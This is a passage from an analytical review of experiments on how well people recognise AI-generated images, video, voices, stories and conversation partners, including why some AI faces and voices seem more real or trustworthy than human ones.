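Even with the Seedance clips, the reviewers did better than guessing, though they missed most of the fakes. They recognised 40.7% of the generated clips and judged 71.9% of the real ones correctly, so they can have called at most 28.1% of the real clips generated. That puts d′ at about 0.34 or more, where 0 would mean guessing.

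### Why the figures differ

How often people recognise AI images depends heavily on which generator made them. In *What you see is not what you get anymore*, Högemann, Betke and Thomas asked 104 people to classify 50 pictures of landscapes, buildings and interiors, including AI images from five generators. Participants recognised 63.7% of the AI images overall but only 29% of those from one model, FLUX.1-dev. Adding or removing a single generator can therefore change an experiment's overall recognition rate by many percentage points.

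Researchers also differ in whether they screen out unconvincing images. Pavão kept only the most convincing of several attempts, while Roca and colleagues left in images with obvious flaws because they wanted a realistic mix. This probably explains part of the gap between 54% and 62%, though the studies also used different generators. Results within a single experiment also depend on which images are counted. Kellogg Insight's *Are We Any Good at Spotting AI Fakes?* (2025) reports that people in Kamali and colleagues' experiment judged about five in six images correctly. The figure is closer to three in four when the researchers leave out the pictures that almost everyone got right.

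Whether tests with hand-picked or unscreened images are more relevant depends on who is posting. Pavão argues that hand-picked images are closer to what circulates, because people usually share their best result. This is surely true of people who set out to deceive. It is less true of people who post AI images carelessly or as a joke, and unscreened images may be a better guide to what they post.

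The percentage correct in a test depends on the share of fakes as well as on people's ability. About 90% of the clips in Liang and colleagues' collection were generated. With that mix, their reviewers' accuracy rates on generated and real clips give an overall score of about 61%, while an even mix would give 66%. Someone who answered "generated" every time would score 90% on the collection and 50% on an even mix. Guessing therefore averages 50% only when half the items are fake or when people give each answer equally often.

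Viewing time also matters. Pavão's users took 7.3 seconds per image on average, and their slower answers were more accurate. But they chose their own pace, so the slower answers may have come from more careful people, or from images that had flaws to find. Kamali and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that time itself helps, because the website set the viewing time at random.

Pavão also suggests that people need about 15 seconds to beat chance, because his response-time curves for right and wrong answers cross there. If each curve is scaled to the same area, as density curves usually are, the crossing marks where accuracy passes its overall average of 54%, not where people start to beat chance.

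In all these experiments, people knew that some items might be artificial. Sarfraz and colleagues also told viewers to pay attention to motion, edges and rendering, and let them replay each clip as often as they liked. Few people examine a social media feed this way. Andreea Pocol, who led the Waterloo research, pointed out that most internet users see images only in passing, while her participants could study them at length.

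Without the warning, people would probably pay less attention and miss more flaws, which would lower d′. They would probably also be less inclined to answer "AI", which would reduce both hits and false alarms. The laboratory figures therefore probably overstate how many AI images people notice in daily life, and may also overstate how many real photographs they reject.

### Whether people are only guessing

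A common summary of this research is that people can no longer do better than chance. The table gives the results that allow a comparison. Xue and colleagues report d′ themselves; for the other studies, it is calculated from the two rates.

| Experiment | AI material | AI items caught | Real items accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjointly | Gemini 2.5 Flash images | 52% | 49% | 0.03 |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | Veo 3 video | 43% | 64% | 0.18 |
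| Pavão | Hand-picked Midjourney v7 portraits | 51.8% | 55.8% | 0.19 |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | Real footage extended by Wan VACE | 49% | 64% | 0.33 |
| Xue and colleagues | Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney video | 61.5% | 63.5% | 0.66 |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | Stills animated by LTX Video | 79% | 64% | 1.16 |
| Kamali and colleagues | Midjourney, Firefly and Stable Diffusion images from 2024 | 76% | 74% | 1.35 |

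For still images from recent generators, the summary is close to right. Pavão's users scored 53.8%, nearly four standard errors above 50%, so they were probably not guessing on every image, but about four extra correct answers in a hundred have little practical value. For video, the summary was wrong as of late 2025, at least for everyday scenes from the generators that Xue and colleagues tested, though newer systems may have changed this. Sora 2 and Veo 3 can also produce sound, and the silent tests don't show whether sound would help viewers or mislead them.

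In one recent study of portraits, *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), the young adults had a d′ of about 2.1, far above anything in the table. Differences in the generators, the selection of images and the participants could all contribute, but measuring how much each matters would take an experiment that varied them separately. Until then, anyone claiming that people perform at chance needs to name the generator and explain how the researchers chose the images.

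Some people may also be better than others at recognising AI-generated clips, although short tests exaggerate the differences. The top quarter of Xue and colleagues' participants averaged 82%, and the bottom quarter 45%. With only 18 clips, luck alone would give the scores a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, even if everyone had the same ability and all the clips were equally hard. The actual standard deviation was 13.7 points. Much of the gap between the top and bottom quarters is therefore probably luck, and many of the top quarter would score lower on a second set of clips.

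Accuracy varies more from image to image than the averages suggest. In Pavão's set, it ranged from 26% to 87%. People recognised some images easily and were wrong about others roughly three times out of four, rather than guessing at random on each one. These results largely cancelled out in the average.

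## How often people recognise AI voices and AI-written text

On average, people recognise AI voices a little more often than AI images, and AI-written text about as often as they would by guessing. The meta-analysis *As good as chance* reports mean accuracy of 62% for audio and 52% for text. The margins of error are very wide (38% to 83% for audio, 37% to 66% for text), so individual experiments are a better guide.

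### Voices

Synthetic speech was easier to recognise a few years ago. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* reports that people spotted it about 73% of the time in a 2023 experiment by Mai and colleagues. They did equally well in English and Mandarin, and hearing examples of fakes beforehand helped only slightly. In Müller and Choong's listening game, players caught fewer fakes from commercial services than from an older design.

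Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested separately whether people can tell whose voice they are hearing and whether it is real. In the first test, people heard two voices in a row, saying different things, and judged whether they belonged to the same person. Nobody told them that some of the voices were artificial. When one voice was real and the other was its clone, they answered "same person" about 80% of the time. In the second test, people heard one voice at a time and judged whether it was AI-generated. They were right about 60% of the time. If they did equally well on real and cloned voices, their d′ was about 0.5, a little below the 0.66 that Xue and colleagues found for video.

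A listener who answered "same person" every time would score 100% on the pairs behind the 80% figure, so the figure is hard to interpret without the results for pairs of voices from two different people, which Barrington and colleagues also included. People can also notice that a voice sounds like someone they have just heard and still find it artificial, so the figure doesn't measure how many listeners thought the clone was a recording of a real person.

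Both results come from people listening to strangers. Deborah Del Mastro had known her daughter's voice for years, which might have helped her notice a poor copy, but she heard it crying and over the phone. The results can't show whether her familiarity or those conditions would matter more. They do suggest that a clone can preserve enough of a voice for people to match it to the speaker, which is what an impersonator needs most. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) found that clones don't sound more human than real people, though they don't need to in order to work.

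### A test with scam calls

Bhatti and colleagues used material closer to a fraud call. They wrote 10-to-15-second openings for four calls, about bank fraud, tax fraud, a lottery and a prize. For each script, they had one stock AI voice and one hired American man deliver the lines once calmly and once urgently, giving eight AI clips and eight human ones. The AI voices were not copies of particular people, so the experiment tested whether people can hear that a voice is artificial, not whether they can be fooled about who is speaking.

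In a study by Bhatti and colleagues, 22 participants labelled each clip "human", "AI" or "unsure", and were right 37.5% of the time. The researchers conclude that participants did reliably worse than guessing, but they counted every "unsure" as wrong and compared the score with 50%, the expected score for guessing between two options. Choosing at random among all three would give a score of about 33%.

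The clip-by-clip results imply that between 38 and 73 of the 352 answers were "unsure". Excluding those gives a rough corrected accuracy of 42% to 47%, which is hard to distinguish from guessing with 22 listeners and 16 clips. This fits the d′ of about zero that the researchers also report, which is the better summary here.

The most common answer was "human" for six of the eight AI clips and "AI" for five of the eight human ones. Listeners took "um", pauses, stumbles and audible breaths as signs of a person, and often suspected that very smooth or clear voices were AI. The scripts contained the same "uh"s and "um"s whether a person or an AI read them, so listeners who relied on these words could do no better than chance. Listeners also treated monotonous delivery as a sign of AI, but several of the human recordings were monotonous.

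The recordings may have caused some of those false alarms. All the human clips came from two men reading out hesitations that somebody else had written, and people who hesitate because they are thinking may sound more natural. An experiment with more speakers, talking freely, could well find fewer real voices mistaken for AI.

A few participants ignored the sound and labelled the bank scripts "AI" because they assumed that banks use automated callers. That assumption is sensible for phone calls in general, but it couldn't help here because the test used human voices for half of the bank clips. Participants who had attended cybersecurity awareness programmes did only slightly better than the whole group, getting an average of 9.6 of the 16 clips wrong compared with 10.

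### How context changes listening

Outside a laboratory, people usually have some indication of where a voice comes from and whether to be wary of it. Erscoi and Kinnunen varied this context in an experiment where participants acted as moderators on a social media platform. Some read that the recordings came from a promising new technology, and others that a malicious actor was targeting the platform's users. They also saw either pleasant or unpleasant pictures before the clips. In one condition, the audio carried a label attesting to its source. Participants then marked any stretch of speech they thought was synthetic.

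None of this had a clear overall effect on accuracy, but it changed how people worked. When a label marked the source as trustworthy, people spent about 32 seconds less on each clip and were more likely to place a mark and then delete it. Pleasant pictures cut the time by about 33 seconds. People who had read the warning took 22 seconds less than those who had read about the promising technology, though one might expect a warning to make people slower and more careful.

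So a reassuring label may lead people to check less. The experiment found no loss of accuracy, but it split 47 people among several conditions, so a modest loss would have been easy to miss.

The most striking result, that people did worse than chance on fully synthetic speech, depends on an unusual way of scoring. Erscoi and Kinnunen divided each clip into windows of a fifth of a second and checked whether the listener had marked each one. A listener who flags one odd-sounding word in a fully synthetic 12-second clip has caught the fake. But her flag, even with the margin the researchers allowed for slow reactions, covers only two or three of the 60 windows, so she scores 5% or less. A low score on these clips therefore means that people left most of the synthetic speech unmarked, which they could do even if they recognised the clips as fake. It isn't comparable with the 60% in Barrington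 and colleagues' experiment.

Other experiments have found that context does affect the answers themselves. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* describes two such experiments. In one, prior information about possible fakes changed how well people recognised them. In the other, students' judgments varied when the material had political connotations.

### News, stories and poems

*Can Humans Tell?* reaches the firmest conclusion on text, that people "cannot" tell AI-written news from human writing. Readers rated short news items on two sliders, one from "certainly machine" to "certainly human" and the other from "certainly fake" to "certainly legitimate", so they judged origin and truth separately. Across 2,318 judgments, the average source rating was almost the same for human and machine-written items, and it varied little among the six models that had written the machine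 items.

This is weaker evidence than the number of judgments suggests, because about 98% of the items were machine-written. If the judgments were split in the same proportion, only about 46 concerned human writing. With so few, the true difference could be as large as a third of a standard deviation, which would mean people had a small ability to tell human from machine writing (a d′ of roughly 0.3).

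*Can Humans Tell?* also treats an average rating near the middle of the slider as chance performance, although readers who were confident in opposite directions would produce the same average. Its counts conflict too, because 1,054 participants who each judged at least five items would have made more than 5,000 judgments, which is more than the paper reports. The six models, which include GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and three small open ones, are all old now. The result fits with other research on short texts, but it would not be convincing alone.

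The evidence on fiction is better. In *Bot or not*, Sears and Weisberg (2026) had 905 people read both human-written and AI-generated short stories and guess where each came from. The readers did no better than chance. The Chinese newspaper 新京报 (Beijing News), in *国外一项研究显示，AI生成小说的沉浸感更受欢迎* (2026), reports that they guessed correctly about 40% of the time in one of the two guessing experiments and about 52% in the other. Some coverage, including The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026), gave only the lower figure, reporting that four in ten participants could identify the chatbot's stories.

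If guessing would have earned 50%, a score of 40% from several hundred readers is too low to be chance, so something in the stories probably misled readers in that experiment. But the result did not appear in the other experiment, and the whole study used only three human stories and three AI versions based on them. With so few stories, one unusually convincing one could change the average a lot.

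Weisberg, quoted in The Star, says people underestimate what AI can write because they think creative writing needs emotional understanding and lived experience. A reader who believes this will assume that a person wrote a moving story. Mistaking a person's writing for AI's can harm writers. According to Marketplace's *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?* (2026), authors have lost publishing deals or had their books withdrawn after being accused of using AI.

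An informal test by the fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence (2025) had a similar result with even shorter fiction. Readers of his blog did no better than chance at telling very short stories by published authors from ones by ChatGPT. One of the authors took the test and got four of five guesses wrong. Lawrence warns that the test was not rigorous and notes that about 15% of people would get at least six of eight stories right by luck.

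Köbis and Mossink found in 2021 that people could tell AI poems from human ones when the AI poems were picked at random, but not when a person had chosen the best. By 2024, people couldn't reliably tell them apart even without this selection. In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, Porter and Machery (2024) used the first poems that ChatGPT-3.5 produced in the style of ten well-known poets, including Shakespeare, Dickinson and Plath. Each of 1,634 people judged five AI poems and five real ones. They were right 46.6% of the time, which is slightly but statistically significantly below chance across more than 16,000 judgments. The model is now several generations old, so the result is mainly of historical interest, but it shows that a model needn't be advanced to write short poems that most readers mistake for human work.

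### Conversation

In a Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, an interrogator exchanges messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, gave students and online workers five minutes to chat with both at once, then asked them to choose the human.

Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human over the real person in 73% of its games when it was instructed to play a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Guessing would have produced a figure of about 50%. By the usual formula for side-by-side choices, being right 27% of the time corresponds to a d′ of about −0.87. The interrogators were noticing a real difference between the two partners but drawing the wrong conclusion from it.

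Without the character, the same model won only 36% of its games, so interrogators correctly picked the human nearly two times in three. A few paragraphs of instructions were therefore enough to make interrogators choose wrongly most of the time. GPT-4o, also without a character, won 21%. ELIZA, a simple 1960s program that mostly turns the user's statements into questions, won 23%, which suggests that some interrogators choose wrongly even against a very weak opponent.

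Many interrogators spent their five minutes on small talk or on questions about feelings and opinions, which a model trained on vast amounts of human conversation handles well. The few who made bizarre remarks or tried commands designed to make a chatbot drop its instructions tended to do better. This suggests that interrogators failed partly because of the questions they chose. The same tricks may not work on current models, whose developers have had time to train against them.

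The result also depends on the human partners. An interrogator compares the machine with a particular stranger, who may be bored, terse or trying to be funny. A model that plays a relaxed, slangy young person may win partly because the stranger seems stiff.

### Readers who are rarely wrong

The main evidence that some people can recognise AI-written text comes from a study by Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer. They paid people to read 300 English non-fiction articles, half of them written by AI, and to say whether each was AI-generated and explain why in a paragraph. People who seldom used chatbots did about as well as guessing, while those who often used them for writing did far better. A majority vote among five of these frequent users was wrong about only one of the 300 articles, which made it more accurate than most of the detection software the researchers tried.

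Majority voting accounts for some of this. If five readers were each right 90% of the time and made their mistakes independently, the majority would be right about 99% of the time. But voting only helps if the readers can already do better than chance, because the majority of five people who were guessing would still be right half the time.

The experts relied heavily on words that chatbots overuse, but they also considered how formal, clear and original each article was. The researchers tried to fool them by having software paraphrase some of the articles and by telling a model to avoid the signs the experts had described. The experts still caught nearly all the AI-written articles. They were probably not relying on vocabulary alone, since a model can easily leave out a word such as "delve".

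Frequent users probably do well because they have seen a lot of text they knew was AI-generated. Most people never find out which of the texts they read were written by a machine, so they can't learn which signs to trust. Brief feedback may not be enough to teach them. It did not help the readers in Jakesch and colleagues' experiments, though they saw only a few short texts.

It is unclear whether the experts would do as well now, because the articles came from 2024 models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro). The words that chatbots overuse keep changing, so a reader who memorised a list of them in 2024 would now miss some AI text and suspect some human writers of using AI. A reader who still uses chatbots every day may have learned the new patterns without trying.

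The short-story experiments offer some support for the second possibility. Sears and Weisberg found that participants who said they knew a lot about AI were more accurate, while those who said they knew a lot about literature were not. *Can Humans Tell?* also reports that readers who said they were familiar with fake news were better at judging the source of the items. But these are correlations with self-reports, and neither study found readers who were close to perfect. To show that the skill has lasted, researchers would need to test frequent users on full-length articles from current models, mixed with recent human writing, since human style has been changing as well.

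### Why length and interaction matter

The experts read whole articles, while most of the readers who failed saw a profile, a poem or a brief news item. This could explain a large part of the gap, because a longer text gives readers more weak clues to combine.

Suppose that each passage of a text gives a reader a slight hint about whether AI wrote it, with a d′ of 0.3, and that the hints are independent. When the reader combines n passages, the average difference between AI and human texts grows in proportion to n, but the random variation grows only in proportion to √n, so the combined d′ is 0.3 × √n. For a reader with no bias, this gives the following results.

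| Passages read | d′ | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 56% |
| 4 | 0.6 | 62% |
| 16 | 1.2 | 73% |
| 64 | 2.4 | 88% |

A reader who does barely better than chance on one paragraph could therefore be right about a long report most of the time. In practice the gain is smaller, partly because an author's passages share the same habits, and the tenth example of a habit adds less evidence than the second. Readers also get tired. In *Can Humans Tell?*, accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 items and then fell after about 30, as people increasingly answered "fake".

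More text helps only if the reader is using valid cues. If d′ is zero per passage, reading a thousand passages is no better than reading one. If the cues are misleading, more text makes the reader less accurate. At a d′ of −0.3 per passage, someone who reads 16 passages would be right only 27% of the time. This is one reason the benefit of longer text depends on the reader's experience with chatbots. In Russell and colleagues' study, occasional users read the same long articles as the experts but did about as well as guessing.

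A short voice clip is at the other extreme. The scam-call scripts had about 50 words each, which leaves little time for an odd stress or a misplaced pause to occur, let alone recur. Still, in experiments with political speeches, people were better at telling real from fake when they could also hear or see the speaker than when they had only the text, according to *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection*. They also found fakes harder to recognise when software had produced the voice than when an actor had.

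In a conversation, a person can choose what evidence to collect, whereas someone reading an article has only what is on the page. An interrogator can ask for the kind of answer that a machine is likely to get wrong. In principle this should make conversation the easiest test, but the model adapts its replies to the questions, its operator can give it a character in advance, and a five-minute test allows only a handful of messages. An interrogator who uses those messages for small talk learns little more than someone who reads a short profile.

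On the phone, the caller can take even this advantage away by limiting how much of the voice the listener hears. Del Mastro was on the line for hours but heard what seemed to be her daughter's voice only twice, so she had little more than two short clips to judge whether it was really her daughter.

Length is also less useful when only part of the material is artificial. People often edit chatbot drafts or add their own paragraphs, and an impostor can splice a few synthetic words into a genuine recording. Earlier research cited by Erscoi and Kinnunen found that detection rates fall substantially when real and synthetic speech are mixed. If an hour of authentic speech contains one altered sentence, that sentence may last three seconds, and the rest of what the listener hears suggests that the recording is real.

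## Why some AI faces and voices seem more real or more trustworthy than human ones

In most experiments so far, people accepted AI material as genuine about as often as they accepted real material, or less often. Some experiments with faces found that they accepted it more often, and other experiments found that people rated AI faces or voices as more trustworthy than human ones. Together, these results don't show that people trust AI faces more than real ones, because looking real and seeming trustworthy are separate qualities. A police mugshot, for example, usually looks real without looking trustworthy. Whether people would rely on a face, such as by sending the person money, is a third question, which researchers have seldom studied.

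### Faces that pass more often than photographs

Nightingale and Farid (2022), in *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy*, matched 400 StyleGAN2 faces with 400 photographs of people of similar age, race, gender and overall appearance. When 315 people judged, one face at a time, whether each was real or synthetic, they were right 48.2% of the time. Another 219 people, who were trained to spot common flaws and given feedback after each face, were right 59.0% of the time. A third group of 223 rated how trustworthy each face looked, from 1 to 7. The synthetic faces scored 7.7% higher on average, according to Lancaster University's *AI generated faces are MORE trustworthy than real faces say researchers*.

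Scientific American reports average ratings of 4.82 for synthetic faces and 4.48 for real ones, a gap of about a third of a point. A percentage is a poor measure of this gap, because the rating scale starts at 1 and has no true zero.

The 48.2% accuracy, close to the 50% expected from guessing, averages two different results. Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023) separated the faces by race in *AI Hyperrealism*. Participants had judged 69.5% of the White AI faces to be human, but only 52.2% of the White photographs. For AI faces and photographs of other races, the figures were 50.5% and 51.3% respectively. Accuracy was therefore about 41% on White faces and 50% on the rest. White faces made up a quarter of the set, so if participants saw every group equally often, these rates give an overall accuracy of about 48%, with White faces accounting for the whole shortfall below 50%.

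Miller and colleagues then showed the White faces to 124 new participants, all White adults living in the United States. The participants judged 65.9% of the AI faces and 51.1% of the photographs to be human. Their average d′ was −0.49. Four of the five faces they most often called human were AI-generated, and four of the five they most often called AI were real. Participants who made more mistakes about AI faces tended to feel more confident.

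These viewers judged almost half of the photographs to be AI-generated, which people rarely do in daily life. A bias toward answering "AI" cannot explain the negative d′, but it does leave room for AI faces to be judged real more often than photographs. Someone who accepts nearly every profile picture as real would show little or no hyperrealism, because AI faces could hardly be accepted more often than photographs already are.

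### Face-space and misleading impressions

Miller and colleagues based their explanation on face-space theory, which the psychologist Tim Valentine proposed in 1991. The theory treats each face as a point in a many-dimensional space with the average face at the centre. Most faces cluster near the centre and are easy to confuse with their neighbours, so people find them familiar, and often attractive, but hard to remember. Distinctive faces lie further out, have few neighbours and are easier to remember.

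A generator learns the most common features of its training photographs and may produce them too often, which would make its faces cluster around the average face. About 69% of StyleGAN2's training photographs showed White people, so this clustering could be strongest for White faces. The racial difference in the results fits this explanation. Miller and colleagues did not test it directly, but they recommend comparing generators trained on different mixes of faces.

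The researchers did test what the theory predicts about people's impressions. Each of 610 new participants rated faces from the same set on one of 14 attributes, such as symmetry or how memorable a face was. Nobody told them that some of the faces were artificial, and the researchers excluded the 44 who guessed. As predicted, the AI faces seemed more average, more familiar, more attractive and less memorable than the photographs.

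The lens model combines these ratings with the earlier participants' judgments. The table shows each attribute's contribution in standardised units. A positive contribution means the attribute led viewers to accept AI faces as human more often than photographs, and a negative one means it helped them tell the two apart.

| Attribute | Stronger in | Viewers took it as a sign of | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
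| Good proportions | AI faces | A human | +0.47 |
| Familiarity | AI faces | A human | +0.11 |
| Memorability | Photographs | AI | +0.10 |
| Attractiveness | AI faces | AI | −0.15 |
| Symmetry | AI faces | AI | −0.15 |
| Consistent lighting | AI faces | AI | −0.07 |
| The other eight attributes together | | | −0.10 |
| Left unexplained | | | +0.22 |

The contributions add up to the total effect of 0.41, apart from rounding. Proportion misled viewers far more than anything else. StyleGAN2's faces looked better proportioned than real ones, but viewers may have expected AI faces to look misshapen, as older generators' faces often did. Symmetry helped viewers somewhat here, although according to the British Psychological Society's article they neglected it. They did not use how average a face looked, although the AI faces differed from the photographs in this respect.

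By these figures, the attributes account for slightly less than half of the hyperrealism effect, because the helpful impressions offset much of the error caused by the misleading ones. Miller and colleagues, however, conclude that the attributes explain most of the effect.

Nevertheless, a classification program that used only the average ratings correctly sorted 93 of the 100 AI faces and 95 of the 100 photographs, an accuracy of 94%. One careful viewer probably could not do as well, because the program had the combined impressions of about 300 people for each face and was trained on other StyleGAN2 faces labelled with the correct answers. The best of the 124 viewers reached 80%.

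Ivory and Nightingale (2026) tested the role of averageness more directly in *Face Averageness as a Predictor of Perceived Realism and Trustworthiness*. They used software to locate 478 points on each of 1,200 faces, then measured how far each face's shape was from the average real face of the same gender and race. The AI faces were about half a standard deviation closer to average than the real ones. But when the researchers divided the faces into 24 groups by source, race and gender, averageness made no significant difference within any group to how often people classified a face correctly.

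Testing 24 groups separately can hide a small effect. In all eight groups of GAN faces, people were worse at spotting the more average ones, by about three percentage points per standard deviation. Even if this pattern is real, GAN faces half a standard deviation closer to average would be only one or two points harder to spot, compared with the two gaps of 15 and 17 points that Miller and colleagues found between White AI faces and photographs.

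The measure covered only face shape, but skin, hair and colour also affect how average a face looks. The result also fits the lens model, in which viewers did not base their judgements on averageness itself. If face-space theory explains hyperrealism, it probably does so through related impressions, such as familiarity and good proportions.

### Older viewers and the selection of faces

Hyperrealism may be stronger in older people. In *When fakes feel real*, Washburn, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed people in a brain scanner a series of faces for three seconds each, and after each face asked them to rate how likely it was to be real or fake. The researchers analysed the ratings of 147 people and the brain scans of 126 of them, 59 aged 18 to 37 and 67 aged 60 to 89.

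On a scale from −5 (certainly fake) to 5 (certainly real), both age groups gave the photographs an average of just under 0.2. Younger adults rated the AI faces slightly higher, at 0.43, while older adults rated them at 1.28. Because both groups rated the photographs about the same, a general lean toward answering "real" cannot explain the older adults' higher ratings for AI faces. *Human perception of AI-generated post-treatment orthodontic facial images* also found that older viewers were more likely to mistake AI-enhanced pictures for real ones.

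When participants looked at AI faces, the scans showed less activity in the anterior insula, a region that helps people notice important or suspicious things. The more real a face seemed to them, the lower the activity there was. University of Florida's *Deepfake faces appear "hyperreal." These brain scans may explain why* (2026) presents this as a possible reason why the faces convince people, but it could equally be a result of people finding them convincing. The difference in activity was no larger in older adults, so it does not explain why their ratings differed more.

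*People frequently perceive AI-generated faces as more authentic than real faces* (Dolan, 2023) describes an earlier experiment in which neuroscientists could tell from people's brain activity, better than chance, whether a face was AI-generated, even when the people looking at it could not say. Like the 94% classifier, this suggests that people register differences that they don't use when they answer.

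The choice of pictures probably inflates some of these results. Washburn and colleagues picked their AI faces by hand from a much larger pool, leaving out any with obvious flaws or poor quality, but drew the photographs at random from a large collection. Odd lighting or a strange expression might therefore have ruled out an AI face but not a photograph.

Tucciarelli, Vehar and colleagues (2022) tested how selecting the most real-looking faces affects results in *On the realness of people who do not exist*. Their first experiment used only the half of the AI faces and the half of the photographs that a few pilot viewers had found most real. Participants judged the AI faces real more often than the photographs. In a later experiment, 116 people judged faces drawn from the full set. They easily recognised the discarded AI faces as fake and judged the selected ones real only about as often as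 photographs.

Like Pavão, Miller and colleagues defend screening out bad AI faces because people who post AI faces do the same. They add that faces of every race in Nightingale and Farid's set were screened the same way, so screening cannot explain why only the White faces seemed hyperreal. This second point is good evidence that the effect was real for those faces, but it does not show how large the effect would be elsewhere.

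The evidence also comes mostly from one generator, StyleGAN2, which all four of these teams used, including Washburn and colleagues in 2026. The newer generators discussed earlier have not produced the same effect. Pavão's users accepted the Midjourney portraits less often than the photographs, and Conjointly's respondents accepted AI images and photographs about equally often. Hyperrealism in faces may therefore be peculiar to StyleGAN2, and each new generator does not necessarily make faces seem more human than the last.

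### More trustworthy without looking more real

AI faces that look less real can still seem more trustworthy. *AI-Generated Faces are Becoming More Trustworthy*, by Alexis McGuire and colleagues, compared photographs, GAN faces and faces from a diffusion model. The diffusion faces looked less real than the GAN faces. But when a new group of participants rated trustworthiness from 1 to 7, the diffusion faces averaged 4.70, the GAN faces 4.36 and the photographs 4.03, according to Lancaster University's *AI faces trusted more than faces of real people warn researchers*. McGuire suggests that different psychological mechanisms may drive judgments of realism and trustworthiness.

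The 169 people who judged whether the faces were real were right 58.4% of the time. This score is a poor measure of their ability, because if the three kinds of face appeared equally often, someone who answered "AI" every time would have scored 67%.

McGuire and colleagues found a gap in trustworthiness of 0.33 points between GAN faces and photographs, almost the same as the 0.34 that Nightingale and Farid found in 2022. McGuire and colleagues showed new raters both sets of pictures from the earlier study, so their result confirms the difference for those pictures but is weaker evidence about AI faces in general than a new set would have given. Both averages were nearly half a point lower than in 2022, so a score such as 4.36 has little meaning except in comparison with other faces in the same experiment.

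Smiling cannot explain why the GAN faces seemed more trustworthy. People tend to trust smiling faces more, but in Nightingale and Farid's set, only 58.8% of the synthetic faces were smiling, compared with 65.5% of the photographs. The researchers suggested that synthetic faces seem trustworthy because they look average. When Ivory and Nightingale tested this on McGuire and colleagues' ratings, more average faces seemed more trustworthy in ten of the 24 groups and less trustworthy in one, with no clear relationship in the other 13. The increase was largest for White female GAN faces, while East Asian GAN faces showed no clear change.

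Raters may simply have preferred the diffusion faces because they looked like stock pictures rather than snapshots, and might have preferred that look in real photographs too. Adobe trained Firefly, which generated the faces, on stock pictures and openly licensed images, while the photographs came from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Stock pictures often show well-lit people posing to look pleasant and competent. An experiment that included real stock photographs could test this explanation.

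A polished appearance could also explain why judgments of trustworthiness and realness diverged. In experiments by Miller and colleagues and by Tucciarelli and colleagues, viewers were less likely to judge attractive faces to be real. A very attractive, evenly lit face may seem pleasant to someone rating trustworthiness but suspicious to someone looking for AI.

### Voices

Findings about faces may not carry over to voices. The ability to spot fakes seems to differ between the two, according to *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*. Lavan and colleagues looked for hyperrealism in two kinds of AI voice: clones of 40 real people, and generic voices from a tool that invents a speaker of a chosen gender, age and accent. Fifty listeners compared the clones with recordings of the 40 people, and another 50 compared the generic voices with the same recordings.

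| | Generic AI voices | Recordings heard with them | Clones | Recordings heard with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged human | 41% | 81% | 58% | 62% |
| Trustworthiness (0 to 100) | 57.9 | 53.8 | 58.9 | 57.1 |
| Dominance (0 to 100) | 58.1 | 40.4 | 49.4 | 44.0 |

Neither kind of AI voice passed as human more often than the human recordings did. Like the diffusion faces, the generic voices seemed much less human to listeners but slightly more trustworthy. The clones passed as human almost as often as the recordings, and were rated slightly more trustworthy, but that difference could have been chance. The clones did not seem more human than the recordings even though the researchers had removed breaths and hesitations from the recordings, which should have given the clones an advantage.

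Listeners judged recordings of real people to be human 81% of the time when the fakes were generic AI voices, but only 62% of the time when the fakes were clones, although the real recordings were identical. In a further experiment that mixed real, generic and cloned voices, the figure was 72%. People seem to doubt real voices more when the fakes among them are convincing. Lavan and colleagues point out that the same effect could have made people less likely to accept real photographs in the face experiments.

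Zhou, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) found a clearer advantage for clones in *Voice "Cloning" is Style Transfer*. They recorded 86 people in the United States who were not native English speakers, then cloned their voices with three widely used systems. Listeners heard the recordings and clones in random order, without knowing which were which, and rated them from 1 to 5. Listeners rated the clones as more humanlike, more authoritative and warmer (averaging 2.8 for warmth, against 2.4 for the recordings). They also said they would be more willing to trust instructions from the clones and to have an intimate conversation with them.

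The clones had lost much of the speakers' accents. Listeners thought the clones sounded more like native English speakers, and accent-recognition software classified every clone from one of the systems as speaking a variety such as American, British or Australian English. The clones also sounded more alike than the original speakers did. A program trained to identify 43 speakers from their recordings was right 85% of the time on new sentences, but a program trained and tested on the clones was right only 53% of the time.

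The clones may have earned more trust because they lost the speakers' accents. All 177 listeners spoke only English, and they may have preferred fluent speech in a familiar accent, whether a person or software produced it. Cloning native speakers with the same method would help show whether the change of accent or cloning itself raised trust. Lavan and colleagues' speakers mostly had American or British accents, and their clones gained little in trustworthiness, which fits the accent explanation. The higher "humanlike" scores don't contradict Lavan and colleagues' finding on hyperrealism. Zhou and colleagues deliberately left the word vague, and a listener can call a voice humanlike while suspecting that software produced it.

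A smoother accent might help a fraudster pass as a bank employee to a stranger, but it could give away a clone of someone the listener knows. Lavan and colleagues cite research in which voice clones seemed warmer and more competent than real recordings only to listeners who did not know the speaker. When listeners knew the speaker, their ratings depended on how closely the clone resembled that person.

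### From ratings to reliance

A difference of a third of a point on a seven-point scale may not change what anyone does. Raters in these experiments risked nothing by calling a face trustworthy, and Zhou and colleagues' listeners only predicted how they would behave. The question "how trustworthy is this face?" may also be too broad. Chicago Booth describes research in which people largely agreed on what a trustworthy person looked like for a given task, but the face varied by task, so a trustworthy mechanic looked different from someone to trust with a child.

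Tucciarelli and colleagues came closer to measuring reliance. Three months after their first experiment, they showed about 55 of the same people each face again, followed by a cloud of letters and a number presented as the pictured person's estimate of how many letters there were. Participants then gave their own estimate, with a bonus for accuracy, and the researchers measured how close it was to the suggested number.

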